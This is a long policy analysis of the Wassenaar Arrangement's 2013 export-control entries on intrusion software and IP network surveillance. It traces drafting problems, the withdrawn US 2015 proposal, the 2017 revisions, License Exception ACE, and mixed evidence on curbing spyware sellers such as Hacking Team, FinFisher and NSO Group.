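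Anderson gave the most detailed reply to such worries, arguing that the entries are narrow because "specially designed" excludes tools that just happen to be useful for intrusion. Wassenaar's General Software Note also exempts software in the public domain, and software sold at retail without restriction that users can install without substantial help from the supplier. Similar exemptions apply to public technology and basic scientific research. Privacy International was also fairly confident that the language would protect researchers, although it noted that most countries had no definition of "specially designed".

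The reply works well for Metasploit, a free penetration-testing framework. Anyone can download it, so it is exempt whatever it does. But some companies sell similar frameworks only to customers they have checked, to keep the tools away from criminals. These products are not on unrestricted sale and may lose the exemption. The phrase "specially designed" doesn't exclude them either, since they are made to generate and deliver exploits. A company could therefore need a license because it screens its customers, when it would not need one if it sold to anyone.

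The retail exemption also leaves some seriously harmful products uncontrolled. BlackShades, a $40 spyware program, was sold openly, so the controls did not cover it. Anderson acknowledged that attackers linked to governments had used it against dissidents. Other laws, such as those on wiretapping devices, can reach the sellers of such programs, but the 2013 entries were clearly too narrow in this respect.

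The result is similar for malware sandboxes. The free Cuckoo Sandbox is exempt because it is public. A company that sells a sandbox in a security appliance, with installation and support, can't rely on that exemption. Under the US test for "specially designed", the company would have to argue that the product has no properties peculiarly responsible for running malware, which would be difficult because the isolation and recording are there for that purpose. Even if the sandbox is a kind of hypervisor, the exclusion for hypervisors may not help, because it only prevents them from counting as intrusion software. Read literally, it does not exempt a hypervisor specially designed to operate intrusion software.

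So the reply deals with much free software but leaves the commercial security industry uncertain. Anderson accepted that the boundary was unclear for delivery tools, and noted that one FinFisher product was based on BackTrack, an open-source kit for security auditors. Anderson advised licensing officials to look beyond a product's technical features to its advertising, business partners and customers. This is sensible, but it makes the decision depend less on the list's description and more on the questions about users and purposes that catch-all controls raise.

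### The "standard execution path" problem

Researchers also thought that the definition rested on a mistake about software. Every program is a sequence of instructions with many branches, and the path through them depends on what the user and other programs do. The definition treats one path as standard and certain changes to it as a sign of intrusion. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) object in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* that changing the path is an everyday technique. Firefox had more than ten thousand official add-ons, each of which inserted outside instructions into the browser's own. Microsoft published a library, Detours, that lets programmers intercept and redirect the functions of other programs. Developers use it to debug and repair software, and malware authors use it too.

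These examples are weaker than they seem, because the definition also includes the evasion condition. A Firefox add-on doesn't defeat any protection, since it uses an interface that the browser's makers provided for add-ons. Bratus and colleagues have a stronger case with security tools. Some servers have to run continuously, so engineers repair their programs without stopping them. The repair tool must first find the parts of the program that address space layout randomization has scattered through memory. The tool arguably "defeats" this protection, although it does so to make the server safer.

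The word "standard" poses a more basic problem, because no test of a program's code reveals its standard path, whereas one can measure the stopping points of a milling machine. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, argues that the phrase can only mean the path the developers intended. It can't mean the usual path, because programs also have to handle rare situations correctly, and some contain old features that hardly anyone uses. Shellshock, a flaw that became public in 2014, arose from such a feature. The developers disowned that behavior only after attackers could exploit it, more than twenty years after it had entered the program.

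Export officials like technical descriptions because they avoid arguments about anyone's purpose. But this definition depended on what the developers of the attacked program intended, and the exporter may never have met them. Bratus adds that if anyone could reliably distinguish intended from unintended behavior, security software could do the same and stop most attacks. A precise version of the definition would therefore require solving one of the central problems of computer security.

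The phrase also misses some attacks. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) note in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that attackers can exploit many flaws, such as mistakes in a program's logic, without supplying any instructions of their own. Such an exploit might still meet the definition if it extracts or modifies data, but not under the part that seems to have been written for exploits.

Listing only the platforms did not avoid these problems, because the boundary between a program and the tools that make or run it keeps changing. Programmers write a function by hand, then put it in a shared library, and later build tools that generate it automatically. Bratus and colleagues asked at which of these steps an unlisted exploit becomes a listed tool. The contributors to Just Security similarly asked whether a line of code that installs a program is the controlled item when that program is FinFisher.

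### The entry on network surveillance

The French proposal became entry 5.A.1.j, on "IP network communications surveillance systems". IP is the Internet Protocol, the basic set of rules for sending data across the internet. A system comes under the entry only if it performs all five of these functions:

1. It analyzes traffic at the application layer, the level of emails, web pages and calls.
2. It extracts selected content and metadata, such as who wrote to whom.
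3. It indexes what it extracts.
4. It can search the results by "hard selectors", such as a person's name, email address or phone number.
5. It can map the relationships of a person or group.

The system must perform the first three on a "carrier class" network, such as a national backbone, and be specially designed for the other two. The entry excludes systems specially designed for marketing or for managing network quality.

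Software can come under 4.D.4 by sixteen routes. The definition of intrusion software has two ways to meet the evasion condition and two ways to meet the function condition, and 4.D.4 lists four relationships that software can have to intrusion software. By contrast, 5.A.1.j has only one route, because a product must have all five functions to be covered.

This probably explains much of the difference in the reaction. In the month the members adopted the entries, Privacy International called the definitions for intrusion software overly broad and the network entry "extremely narrow". Ruohonen and Kimppa trace the later dispute to the intrusion entries, not the network one. According to Anderson, the requirement to map relationships narrowed the network entry the most. The entry still covered the Amesys system and a handful of others that companies marketed to intelligence agencies. It did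 not cover most equipment for deep packet inspection, which reads the contents of internet traffic, including Blue Coat products that had turned up in Syria.

Area's project in Syria shows a drawback of this precision. One company's machines were to collect the traffic, another's would store it, and Area's own software would work out who knew whom. Anderson concluded that only Area's software was likely to match the entry, and doubted that the entry would cover the installation without it. The storage system's maker advertised that customers could export their data to a separate IBM program for mapping relationships. BIS warned sellers not to supply parts separately if they knew that someone would combine them into a listed system, but BIS would have to prove that they knew.

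In 2018 the blog CyberSecPolitics argued that the five functions had also come to describe breach-detection software, which companies use to find intruders in their own networks. Such software also reads traffic, stores and indexes it, searches it by user and draws a graph of who contacts whom. The requirement for a carrier-class network should exclude most of these products, but the entry doesn't define that requirement by speed or capacity. CyberSecPolitics found nothing in the entry that separates a large bank's equipment from a national internet provider's. The list of functions was narrow in 2013 partly because nobody had yet found an ordinary reason to combine them.

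### Could narrower drafting have saved the intrusion entries?

Bratus and colleagues proposed that the entries instead cover "exfiltration software", meaning software that sends out data it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. They argued that surveillance is impossible unless data leaves the target's device. This definition would have been an improvement because it would still have covered FinFisher while excluding recovery tools, updaters and typical proof-of-concept exploits, which don't need to send anyone's data elsewhere.

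The proposal has two weaknesses, though. It would list surveillance software directly, which would seem to cover the spyware samples that researchers exchange. Also, people give permission for a particular use of a program, not for the program itself. A bank may let the penetration testers it hires copy files from its network, while a dissident agrees to nothing, but the same copy of a framework could be used in both cases. An exporter who has to classify the framework before selling it can't know whether the people it is used on will have agreed.

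Another option was to follow the network entry and cover only products that combine several functions: a hidden program on the target's device, covert data collection, a console for managing many targets and a way to disguise where the data goes. This wording would not have covered a malware sandbox. But a vendor could leave one function to a partner, as happened with relationship mapping in the equipment for Syria, and a penetration-testing product that closely imitates a skilled attacker would need most of the same functions.

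Better drafting could therefore have removed most of the accidental cases, and it is fair to blame the drafters for those. But it could not have reliably separated a commercial penetration-testing framework from a spyware suite, because the two differ mainly in who uses them and whether the target has agreed. The Wassenaar members revised the entries in 2017, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items* (2021) recounts, but they kept the concept of intrusion software. More than eight years after the 2013 decision, BIS guidance (2022) still included the question of whether all penetration-testing products fit the definition.

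## What did security researchers object to, and what did they change?

The 2013 entries had no legal force in the United States until BIS wrote them into its own rules. BIS usually does this by publishing a final rule, but in May 2015 it published a proposal and gave the public 60 days to comment. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, called the step unprecedented in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016). He told Congress that while drafting the rule, staff had come to fear that the entry on technology for developing intrusion software would harm cyber defense in both government and industry.

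Most commenters agreed. BIS abandoned the proposal, and the United States did not apply the entries until March 2022.

### The proposal of May 2015

The proposal in the Federal Register required a license to export the listed intrusion and network surveillance items to any country except Canada. The only license exception left was for exports to or on behalf of the US government. BIS would look favorably on applications to supply US companies and their subsidiaries in most countries, private business partners in a group of friendly states, and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It would decide other applications case by case, taking human rights into account.

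Products that "have or support rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities" faced a presumption of denial. A rootkit is software that changes how an operating system behaves, usually to hide something. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. BIS could also ask applicants for the source code that performed the listed functions.

The proposal would have tightened controls on some products already on sale. Many penetration-testing tools contain encryption, and their makers could export them under License Exception ENC. BIS proposed to move these tools to the new entries, where ENC would no longer apply, and to withdraw the exemption for mass-market software. It expected to make up for this by issuing broad licenses for certain customers and destinations.

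### Which problems did BIS add?

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) separates objections to the Wassenaar text from objections to what BIS did with it, though the dispute is often described as a fight over the text. A government that copied the text would have kept the mass-market exemption and had no special policy on rootkits or zero-day exploits. It could also have created exceptions for security research. The entries were on the least sensitive part of the Wassenaar list, which left each member considerable freedom in applying them.

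The policy on rootkits and zero-day exploits was the weakest of BIS's additions. Bratus objected that neither term describes a structural feature of software. Whether an exploit is "zero-day" depends on who already knows about the flaw, so the same code stops being a zero-day exploit when the maker of the flawed software finds out. Kaspersky's antivirus products and Sony's copy-protection software have both used rootkit techniques. BIS answered that a delivery tool with these features was presumably "offensive by design", and that it expected few or no applications for such products. But a penetration-testing framework that lets users add their own exploits will also deliver zero-day exploits, and it is hard to see how its maker could have shown that it was not offensive by design.

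BIS also made the technology entry look broader than necessary by describing it in the proposal as including "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials then told Privacy International that they did not mean to restrict exploit research, or even the sale of exploits, and BIS published a long list of frequently asked questions (FAQs) to explain the limits.

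The remaining problems came from Wassenaar. They included the definition of intrusion software, the listing of any software specially designed to communicate with it, and the technology entry. License exceptions could ease these problems, but BIS could not narrow the entries without departing from what Wassenaar members had agreed.

### What the comments said about ordinary work

The official docket lists 264 comments, while BIS later wrote of almost 300. Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. BIS grouped the objections into three concerns: that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that the licensing burden would fall on legitimate business, and that the technology entry could cripple research. The previous section covered the first, and the other two concerned the daily work of security workers.

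Private vulnerability reports were the most obvious case, because the proposal covered unpublished explanations of how to make an exploit work reliably, though not the exploit itself. Bratus argued that the company often needs that explanation. Without it, engineers tend to block the one sample they received and leave the underlying flaw in place. In several publicly recorded cases, a company first rated a flaw as minor, then raised the rating step by step to critical as the researcher supplied more detail.

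Licensing also suits these exchanges badly because nobody knows in advance who will take part. Wolf told Congress that many of the people who find flaws are self-taught and unknown to the company until they get in touch. The company then has to discuss the flaw with them quickly and in detail. Google (2015) said it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licenses because the rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and some in-person conversations. It asked for a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to a manufacturer to get it fixed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google critical of proposed security tool export controls*.

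The deemed-export rule posed a difficulty for foreign students and colleagues because it treats a disclosure to a foreign person in the United States as an export. Many of Bratus's graduate students at Dartmouth were foreign nationals. According to *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* (Lemos, 2015), the security company Symantec warned that its American researchers might need a license for anything beyond a cursory conversation with co-workers overseas. Synack, which worked with researchers in 35 countries, said such a rule would make its business untenable.

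BIS confirmed that it had planned no exception for transfers within a company. Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security, gave Bratus an example. News of a flaw breaks, and the administrator of a US company's foreign subsidiary wants to check 3,000 devices with Canvas, a commercial penetration-testing tool. Headquarters has already bought Canvas but would have to wait, perhaps for weeks, for a license to send it, while attackers exploited the flaw. Headquarters could run the test from the United States, but might then have to loosen some of the subsidiary's defenses to let the traffic in.

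Training raised similar problems. Leading security conferences earn much of their income from private courses, where speakers spend several days teaching what a one-hour talk can't cover. Unlike the talks, the course materials usually didn't count as published, so the instructor would have needed to know every participant's nationality.

Nondisclosure agreements also made the exemption for published work useless. Bratus's group had studied the security of "smart grid" devices for electricity networks, and could get the devices only by promising confidentiality. Companies that build automatic exploit generators, which software makers use to test their own products, shared their research with universities on the same terms.

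In all four cases the exemption protected people who publish, but security researchers often have good reason to keep a flaw secret until someone has fixed it. A researcher could have avoided the license by announcing that the details would become public, but that would be the more dangerous choice for a flaw in a power station's control system.

These were predictions, mostly from companies with money at stake, and Google's range of figures suggests a rough guess. Still, BIS's own FAQs supported the main points, confirming that unpublished technology for developing exploits would need a license, as would sharing exploit toolkits with a colleague abroad, whatever the purpose.

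### Countries that already applied the entries

Other governments adopted the entries without waiting for the United States. EU members had applied them since the start of 2015, and Israel had adopted them when the Wassenaar members announced them in 2013. In January 2016, Vann H. Van Diepen told Congress on behalf of the State Department that most Wassenaar members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy" (*Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen*, 2016).

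Privacy International used this experience to defend the controls. It agreed that the US draft lacked clear protection for research, and blamed this mainly on BIS's decision to set aside exemptions that Wassenaar provides. But it argued that the entries could work if officials interpreted them as the drafters intended. British officials had told the group that nobody needed a license to report a flaw, known or new, and that the control did not cover jailbreaking software, which removes a phone maker's restrictions. Hacking Team said it was complying with the new rules, and German authorities had received applications to export spyware.

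This is good evidence that a government could apply the text without disrupting security research, but weaker evidence that the text was sound. The British reading of the technology entry was generous, since the entry plainly lists technology for developing intrusion software. A company's lawyers also can't safely rely on what officials in another country have written to a campaign group. And the lack of controversy could mean that few researchers knew about the rules.

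In September 2015, Hewlett-Packard (HP) withdrew from the mobile version of the Pwn2Own contest, due in Tokyo that November, because of Japan's version of the rules. Researchers at Pwn2Own win money for breaking into popular devices and programs. HP sponsored the contest through its Zero Day Initiative, which bought the flaws that contestants demonstrated and passed the details to the manufacturers at once. Jewel Timpe, who managed threat research at HP, told Threatpost, a security news site, that the company had found no clear way to get licenses in the "real time" that the contest demanded. HP had sponsored the Vancouver contest that spring and planned to return, because it found Canada's version of the rules much clearer.

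The organizer, Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, called this the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. It is evidence of a chilling effect because a large company with its own export lawyers gave up a legitimate project over rules already in force, not the American draft. Ruiu also said that HP had spent a million dollars on legal advice, but Timpe would not confirm the figure.

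However, HP did not say that Japan had refused it a license, and Ruiu announced that the contest would go ahead without HP. eWeek's *At Mobile Pwn2Own, $215K Awarded for Android, iPhone Hacks* (2016) reported that the Zero Day Initiative, by then part of Trend Micro, was already running the contest in Tokyo again in October 2016. Gorenc's *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (2017) announced another for November 2017, with a prize pool of more than $500,000. Both contests took place before the Wassenaar members changed the text. Trend Micro may have obtained licenses, organized the transfers differently or accepted a risk that HP would not. The case therefore shows that legal uncertainty can deter a cautious company, but not that the list entries made such contests impossible.

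### The renegotiation

BIS withdrew its draft in late July 2015, days after the comment period closed, and at first planned to write a better one. But the objections to the Wassenaar text remained, and by January 2016 US officials publicly regretted the original deal. Ann Ganzer of the State Department told Congress that with the information now available, "clearly we would have negotiated differently", according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016).

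In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls. According to Hinck, the US delegation took technical experts from the security industry to the talks, but in December 2016 it failed to persuade the other 40 members even to narrow the language. Changes require consensus, so removing a faulty entry is as hard as adding a new one. Members that had applied the entries without much trouble had little reason to reopen them.

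Members of Congress from both parties urged the new Trump administration to try again, and in December 2017 the Wassenaar members agreed to three main changes.

The first change replaced the wording on software that operates or communicates with intrusion software. The entries now cover software for the generation, "command and control", or delivery of intrusion software. This should exclude most malware sandboxes, which don't direct the malware against anyone. It doesn't exclude automatic exploit generators, because "generation" stayed in the text.

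The second change excluded software that only provides basic updates. Hinck adds that the owner or operator of the system must authorize the updates. This seems to settle Bratus's example of a bank that runs a program its maker no longer supports, because the exclusion depends on the bank's permission, not the original maker's.

The third change exempted technology from the list's controls when people exchange it for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them, to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. A note preserves governments' right to check that exporters who rely on these exemptions qualify.

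The other two changes adjusted the technical description, while this last one made control depend on who receives the information and why. The same explanation of an exploit is now off the list if it goes to an engineer who will repair the flaw, but on the list if it goes to someone who wants to use it. For private reports, that is close to what Google had asked for. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who had advised the US delegation, welcomed the result, as did Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017). Hinck was more cautious, pointing out that the definition of intrusion software was as broad as before and might still cover legitimate tools unrelated to disclosure or incident response.

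### License Exception ACE

BIS took nearly four more years to put the revised entries into US law. Its interim rule, *Information Security Controls* (Federal Register, October 2021), reversed most of the choices that had caused trouble in 2015. It left out the policy on rootkits and zero-day exploits. A penetration-testing product with working encryption stayed in the encryption entries, so its maker could keep using ENC. For the remaining items, BIS created a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE).

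BIS postponed the rule's start date from January 19 to March 7, 2022, to prepare more guidance. It issued the final version on May 26.

Whether an exporter can use ACE depends mostly on the recipient. The table summarizes the conditions in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*. Group E contains countries that the United States embargoes or considers sponsors of terrorism. Group D contains countries that raise other security concerns, and its subgroups D:1 and D:5 include China and Russia.

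| Recipient | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a Group E country | No |
| Government user of a Group D country | No, with narrow exceptions for a few partners |
| Private recipient in a D:1 or D:5 country | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the recipient is a favored user |
| Government user of any other country | Yes |
| Private recipient in any other country | Yes |

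The favored users are banks and other financial firms, insurers, civilian medical institutions, and subsidiaries of US companies. They can receive the intrusion items but not the network surveillance systems. When BIS wrote the interim rule, the partners with special treatment were Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Their national incident-response teams can receive listed items to deal with an incident, and their police and courts can receive digital evidence of attacks on favored users.

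ACE also covers deemed exports to private individuals from D:1 and D:5 countries. A Chinese graduate student in Bratus's laboratory would therefore not normally need a license, while an Iranian student still might, because Iran is in Group E.

Whoever the recipient is, an exporter also can't use ACE if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to affect a computer system or its data without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. This condition comes close to the distinction that the entries' drafters could not express in technical terms. A company that sells a penetration-testing framework to a bank can expect the bank to test its own network. But if it sells spyware to a police force, it knows that the targets will not have agreed, so it needs a license even if the police force is in a friendly country.

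The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) give an example of how the conditions fit together. A US company agrees to train the incident-response staff of a business partner in a D:1 country. The training involves listed software and unpublished information about intrusion software. The partner has also invited a few government officials, and they may bring technical experts who advise the government.

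The partner's own staff are private recipients responsible for dealing with incidents, so ACE covers the software they receive. The information is not on the list if it meets the definition of incident response. The officials are government users of a Group D country, and so are the experts, because they act on the government's behalf. ACE does not cover giving them the software, even for incident response, so the company needs a license to do so, even though everyone in the room gets the same software and lesson. The company could presumably avoid this by holding a separate session for the officials with only public material.

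### How much did the repair fix?

Most of what worried researchers in 2015 no longer needs a license. Someone who finds a flaw can explain it privately to a foreign software company. A US company can send testing tools to its subsidiaries in all but the embargoed countries. Catalog courses open to anyone are exempt, and a penetration tester can usually take the software abroad on a laptop. The interim rule drew only 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015. Such a large drop suggests that BIS had met the main objections, though some people may have lost interest after six years.

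It did this mostly without narrowing the entries. The definition of intrusion software stayed the same, and the entries still require a license for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. In the final rule, BIS estimated that about 1,010 shipments of the newly listed intrusion items would qualify for ACE and 50 would need a license. The new entries therefore cover about twenty times as many shipments as the government wanted to review, and the exemptions for certain users and purposes free the others from the license requirement.

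This approach loses much of a list's convenience because a company that relies on ACE has to find out who each customer is, which can be complicated. For example, an airport or internet provider counts as a government user if a government owns 25 percent of its voting shares, and a state university can count as one too.

One company told BIS that having to check for government links would discourage work with foreign researchers and with "bug bounty hunters", who earn rewards for reporting flaws. BIS kept the requirement, arguing that Group D governments could otherwise obtain the tools through intermediaries. Intermediaries are an obvious way around the rule, but government links are hard to check when a company may know a bug bounty hunter only by an email address.

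Commenters also asked BIS to widen the two exemptions to cover research not about a particular flaw or incident. BIS declined, saying much of this sharing was never subject to the control. According to the FAQs, researchers can freely describe attackers' methods or name products they believe have flaws. But unpublished technology for developing intrusion software stays on the list if the recipient is not responsible for fixing anything. Bratus had stressed that researchers design defenses against whole classes of attack by comparing many exploits, often before anyone is ready to publish. ACE allows this kind of exchange with private colleagues in most countries, but not with those in D:1 or D:5 countries unless they are favored users.

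The rule is also complicated enough that BIS made a mistake in drafting it. The interim version let exporters send digital evidence of attacks to anyone in the three partner countries, when BIS had meant to allow only police and courts. The final rule corrected this. It also closed a loophole in the encryption entries. A company could have added encryption to an intrusion tool and exported it under ENC, which had no condition about unauthorized use. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) explains that BIS added a matching condition to ENC.

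BIS estimated that the rule's paperwork would cost $2,520 a year for the whole country. It expected 170 more license applications, including 120 for shipments under older entries, and allowed 29.6 minutes for each at $30 an hour. One commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, though nobody gave BIS an alternative. The estimate covers only the time it takes to fill in the form, not the work of classifying products, investigating customers and taking legal advice, including for exports that turn out not to need a license.

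The May 2022 version of ACE was still in force in August 2026, so these checks remain law. An American researcher who wants to discuss an unpublished exploit technique with a professor in a Group D country must still find out who runs the professor's university and whether the conversation counts as helping to fix a security problem.

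## Did the controls reduce the spyware trade?

The 2013 entries worried security researchers and took up a good deal of their time. That burden would be easier to accept if the entries had kept spyware from repressive governments, as their drafters intended, but the evidence on this is thin and mixed. Two companies whose sales helped prompt the entries, Hacking Team in Milan and FinFisher in Munich, have effectively shut down, both after running into trouble over export licenses. But EU governments have approved most of the surveillance exports companies applied for, and many other sellers remain.

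### Hacking Team's license

In March 2014 Privacy International warned Italian officials that governments in Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt appeared to be using Hacking Team's spyware. EU members did not yet apply the new control-list entries, so the group asked Italy to use a catch-all control, according to its *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*.

From the start of 2015 Hacking Team needed a license to export its spyware, and that April Italy's Ministry of Economic Development gave it a broad one. The license let the company sell its spyware in 46 countries without further approval, according to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked*. The countries included Canada and Japan, but also Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt and Ethiopia. EU countries use such "global" licenses to save work on frequent, similar exports. These licenses make sense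 for goods like valves, but two sales of the same spyware can carry very different risks.

The ministry revoked Hacking Team's global export license at the end of March 2016, and the company then had to apply for individual licenses, according to Motherboard's *Hacking Team Has Lost Its License to Export Spyware*. *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016) reported that the global license had two more years to run and that the company said it still expected approvals for sales outside the EU.

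The entry had not changed that year. But a hacker had published Hacking Team's internal files, and the torture and killing of Giulio Regeni, an Italian graduate student, had strained Italy's relations with Egypt, one of the company's customers. Italy could have used the entry to block these sales from the start, but it initially approved them. The revocation also does not fully explain the company's decline, since Motherboard described Hacking Team as already struggling to survive after the leak.

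### The case against FinFisher

Germany was much stricter. In June 2019 its government told parliament that it had issued no export permits for intrusion software since the license requirement began in 2015, according to *Illegal Spyware Exports*, an account by the German civil-rights group GFF. But in the summer of 2017, FinFisher's spyware, FinSpy, appeared on a fake Turkish opposition website, disguised as an app for anti-government protesters. Technical analysis showed that the company had built this version after the requirement took effect.

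GFF and three other organizations filed a criminal complaint in July 2019. Prosecutors in Munich came to believe that FinFisher's managers had set up a false paper trail, handling the export paperwork through a company in Bulgaria, without a license, while running the business from Munich (WorldECR, 2023). Developers also kept working on the spyware in Munich, with help from colleagues in Romania, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023). One January 2015 contract, worth €5.04 million, covered software, hardware, support and training for Turkey.

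Bulgaria is in the EU and applied the same control list. If the prosecutors are right, the scheme depended on officials not finding out who was really exporting, rather than on a gap in the list's wording.

Investigators searched offices in Germany and Romania in October 2020, and prosecutors later seized the companies' accounts. FinFisher stopped trading and filed for insolvency in March 2022, according to ECCHR, another of the groups behind the complaint. Prosecutors charged four managers in May 2023. Nearly three years later, none of the company's executives had a criminal conviction, according to *Predatorgate*, an article by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups.

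This is the best evidence that the entries had some effect. The license requirement gave prosecutors an offense to investigate, and the investigation closed the company without a verdict. Managers would also have had little reason to disguise their exports if the requirement made no difference to them. But seven years passed between the Turkish contract and the insolvency, and the investigation began only after campaigners and journalists filed a complaint.

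### What the license figures show

For years no one outside government knew how many surveillance exports the EU was approving. In 2017 a group of journalists asked all 28 member states, and 11 refused to answer, according to The Correspondent's *How European spy technology falls into the wrong hands*. Amnesty International (2018) gives the totals from the other 17.

A 2021 EU regulation then made yearly reporting compulsory. The table's figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), and the later ones come from its 2026 report of the same title. The last column shows refusals as a share of all decisions.

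| Period | Applications | Licenses granted | Refusals | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2014 to the 2017 survey (17 countries) | over 330 | 317 | 14 | 4% |
| 2021 | not given | 115 | 35 | 23% |
| 2022 | 288 | 224 | 37 | 14% |
| 2023 | not given | 330 | 20 | 6% |
| 2024 | 320 | 293 | 13 | 4% |

The Correspondent found that about 30 percent of the licenses from 2014 to 2016 were for countries that the watchdog Freedom House rated "not free". Collin Anderson, who had defended the entries as narrow, called the few refusals success stories but thought that governments had mostly failed to follow through on the good intentions behind the rules.

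The totals are a limited guide to the 2013 entries. Intrusion software accounted for only 20 applications in 2022 and 18 in 2024. About three quarters of the applications in both years were for telecommunications interception systems, and the Commission does not report refusals by product type. The Commission also changed its method for the 2022 figures and warns against comparing them closely with earlier ones.

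Companies that expect a refusal may not apply, so a low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that officials are lenient. For other dual-use goods, refusals in 2024 made up about 2.6 percent of refusals and individual licenses combined, so officials still seem to have been somewhat stricter with surveillance products. The gap was much wider in 2022, when the rate was 14 percent for surveillance products and 4.5 percent for other dual-use goods. Either officials have relaxed since then or exporters have learned which applications will fail, and it's impossible to tell which from the totals. A license for one shipment also counts the same in the totals as a license for 46 countries.

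Individual cases are more informative. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) argues that EU states have kept exporting surveillance technology to governments known to abuse it. According to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network, its examples include interception systems and intrusion software from countries such as Bulgaria and Poland, with destinations including Azerbaijan and Rwanda. EU rules tell officials to refuse a license when there is a clear risk of internal repression, and it is hard to see how a careful official could have ruled out that risk for Azerbaijan. However, a license only permits an export, and Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) notes that the Bulgarian licenses do not show whether the companies shipped anything.

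### Israel and the sellers that moved

NSO Group, which is based in Israel rather than the EU, makes Pegasus, the best-known spyware of the past decade. Pegasus can take over a smartphone without its owner clicking on anything. Israel does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Hinck reports that Israeli law adopts the Wassenaar lists automatically, but that Israel cut back its license requirements in 2016 after an attempt to define intrusion software more rigorously. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak 2025) also describes Israel's controls on intrusion software as weaker than those agreed in 2013.

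Israel treats Pegasus as a weapon, so NSO needed government permission to export it regardless of the Wassenaar entries. Pegasus reached abusive customers because Israel was willing to approve the sales. A better definition of intrusion software would not have changed that, so the definition was probably not the main problem.

Export controls also cannot prevent some of the harm. In 2021 the Pegasus Project, an investigation by journalists, found evidence that several EU governments had used Pegasus themselves. A committee of the European Parliament concluded in 2023 that some had broken EU law. But the EU's export controls did not apply, because they restrict what leaves the EU, not what its governments buy or how they use it.

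Sellers have also set up foreign subsidiaries to escape restrictions in any one country. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) draws on a project that mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that companies did this systematically. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers after Israel restricted its exports.

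A company that moves sales to a subsidiary abroad to avoid the license requirement must have found the requirement burdensome. But if the subsidiary makes the same sales, the total trade has not fallen. The United States made such moves easier by applying the control-list entries seven years later than the EU.

### Measures against named companies

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware company, on its Entity List. Anyone who wants to send these companies items covered by US export rules needs a license, which officials refuse by default. Unlike the 2013 entries, which restrict what spyware companies can sell, the Entity List restricts what the listed companies can buy. The US could therefore act against NSO without Israel's agreement and without defining spyware.

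The United States later added visa restrictions for people in the spyware trade. It also imposed Treasury sanctions, which freeze a target's US assets and forbid Americans to do business with the target. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Tal Dilian and his colleague Sara Hamou. Dilian founded Intellexa, which sold spyware called Predator. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Hamou and two other people linked to the company.

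Two months after that, a court in Athens convicted Dilian, Hamou and two others over the use of Predator against journalists, politicians and business figures in Greece. EDRi reports that the sentences total 126 years and 8 months, although each defendant can serve at most eight years and the court suspended the sentences pending appeal. EDRi calls these the first criminal convictions of spyware executives in the EU. Prosecutors brought the charges under Greek privacy and hacking laws, not export law.

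There is little public evidence about how much business the targets lost because of these measures. NSO was still operating in 2026, with an American owner, despite having been added to the Entity List. The effect on banks may matter more than the formal penalty. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told The Record that no one would want to provide banking to a person convicted in absentia. Sanctions can scare off banks in the same way. FinFisher closed after prosecutors seized its accounts.

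Restrictions on named companies don't cover new ones, and the Atlantic Council notes that founders and staff of spyware companies routinely reappear under new names. Controls based on a description of the product apply regardless of who sells it. The two approaches can work together, since a government can use license applications to learn which companies to name.

Britain and France, which had proposed the 2013 entries, began a new diplomatic effort in 2024 called the Pall Mall Process. It produced a voluntary code of practice in 2025 that also covers how governments buy and use hacking tools. Korzak sees the initiative as a sign of renewed political interest. The initiative addresses a real gap, but the governments that abuse spyware have little reason to follow a voluntary code.

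### Did the controls fail?

Much of the evidence suggests that the controls failed. FinSpy reached Turkey without any German permit, Italy licensed sales to Egypt, and companies moved abroad when a government obstructed them. Korzak adds that the entries cover only a very small part of the market. EDRi goes further and calls the European spyware market "effectively unregulated". This description ignores the license requirement, but it is understandable given how governments have used that requirement.

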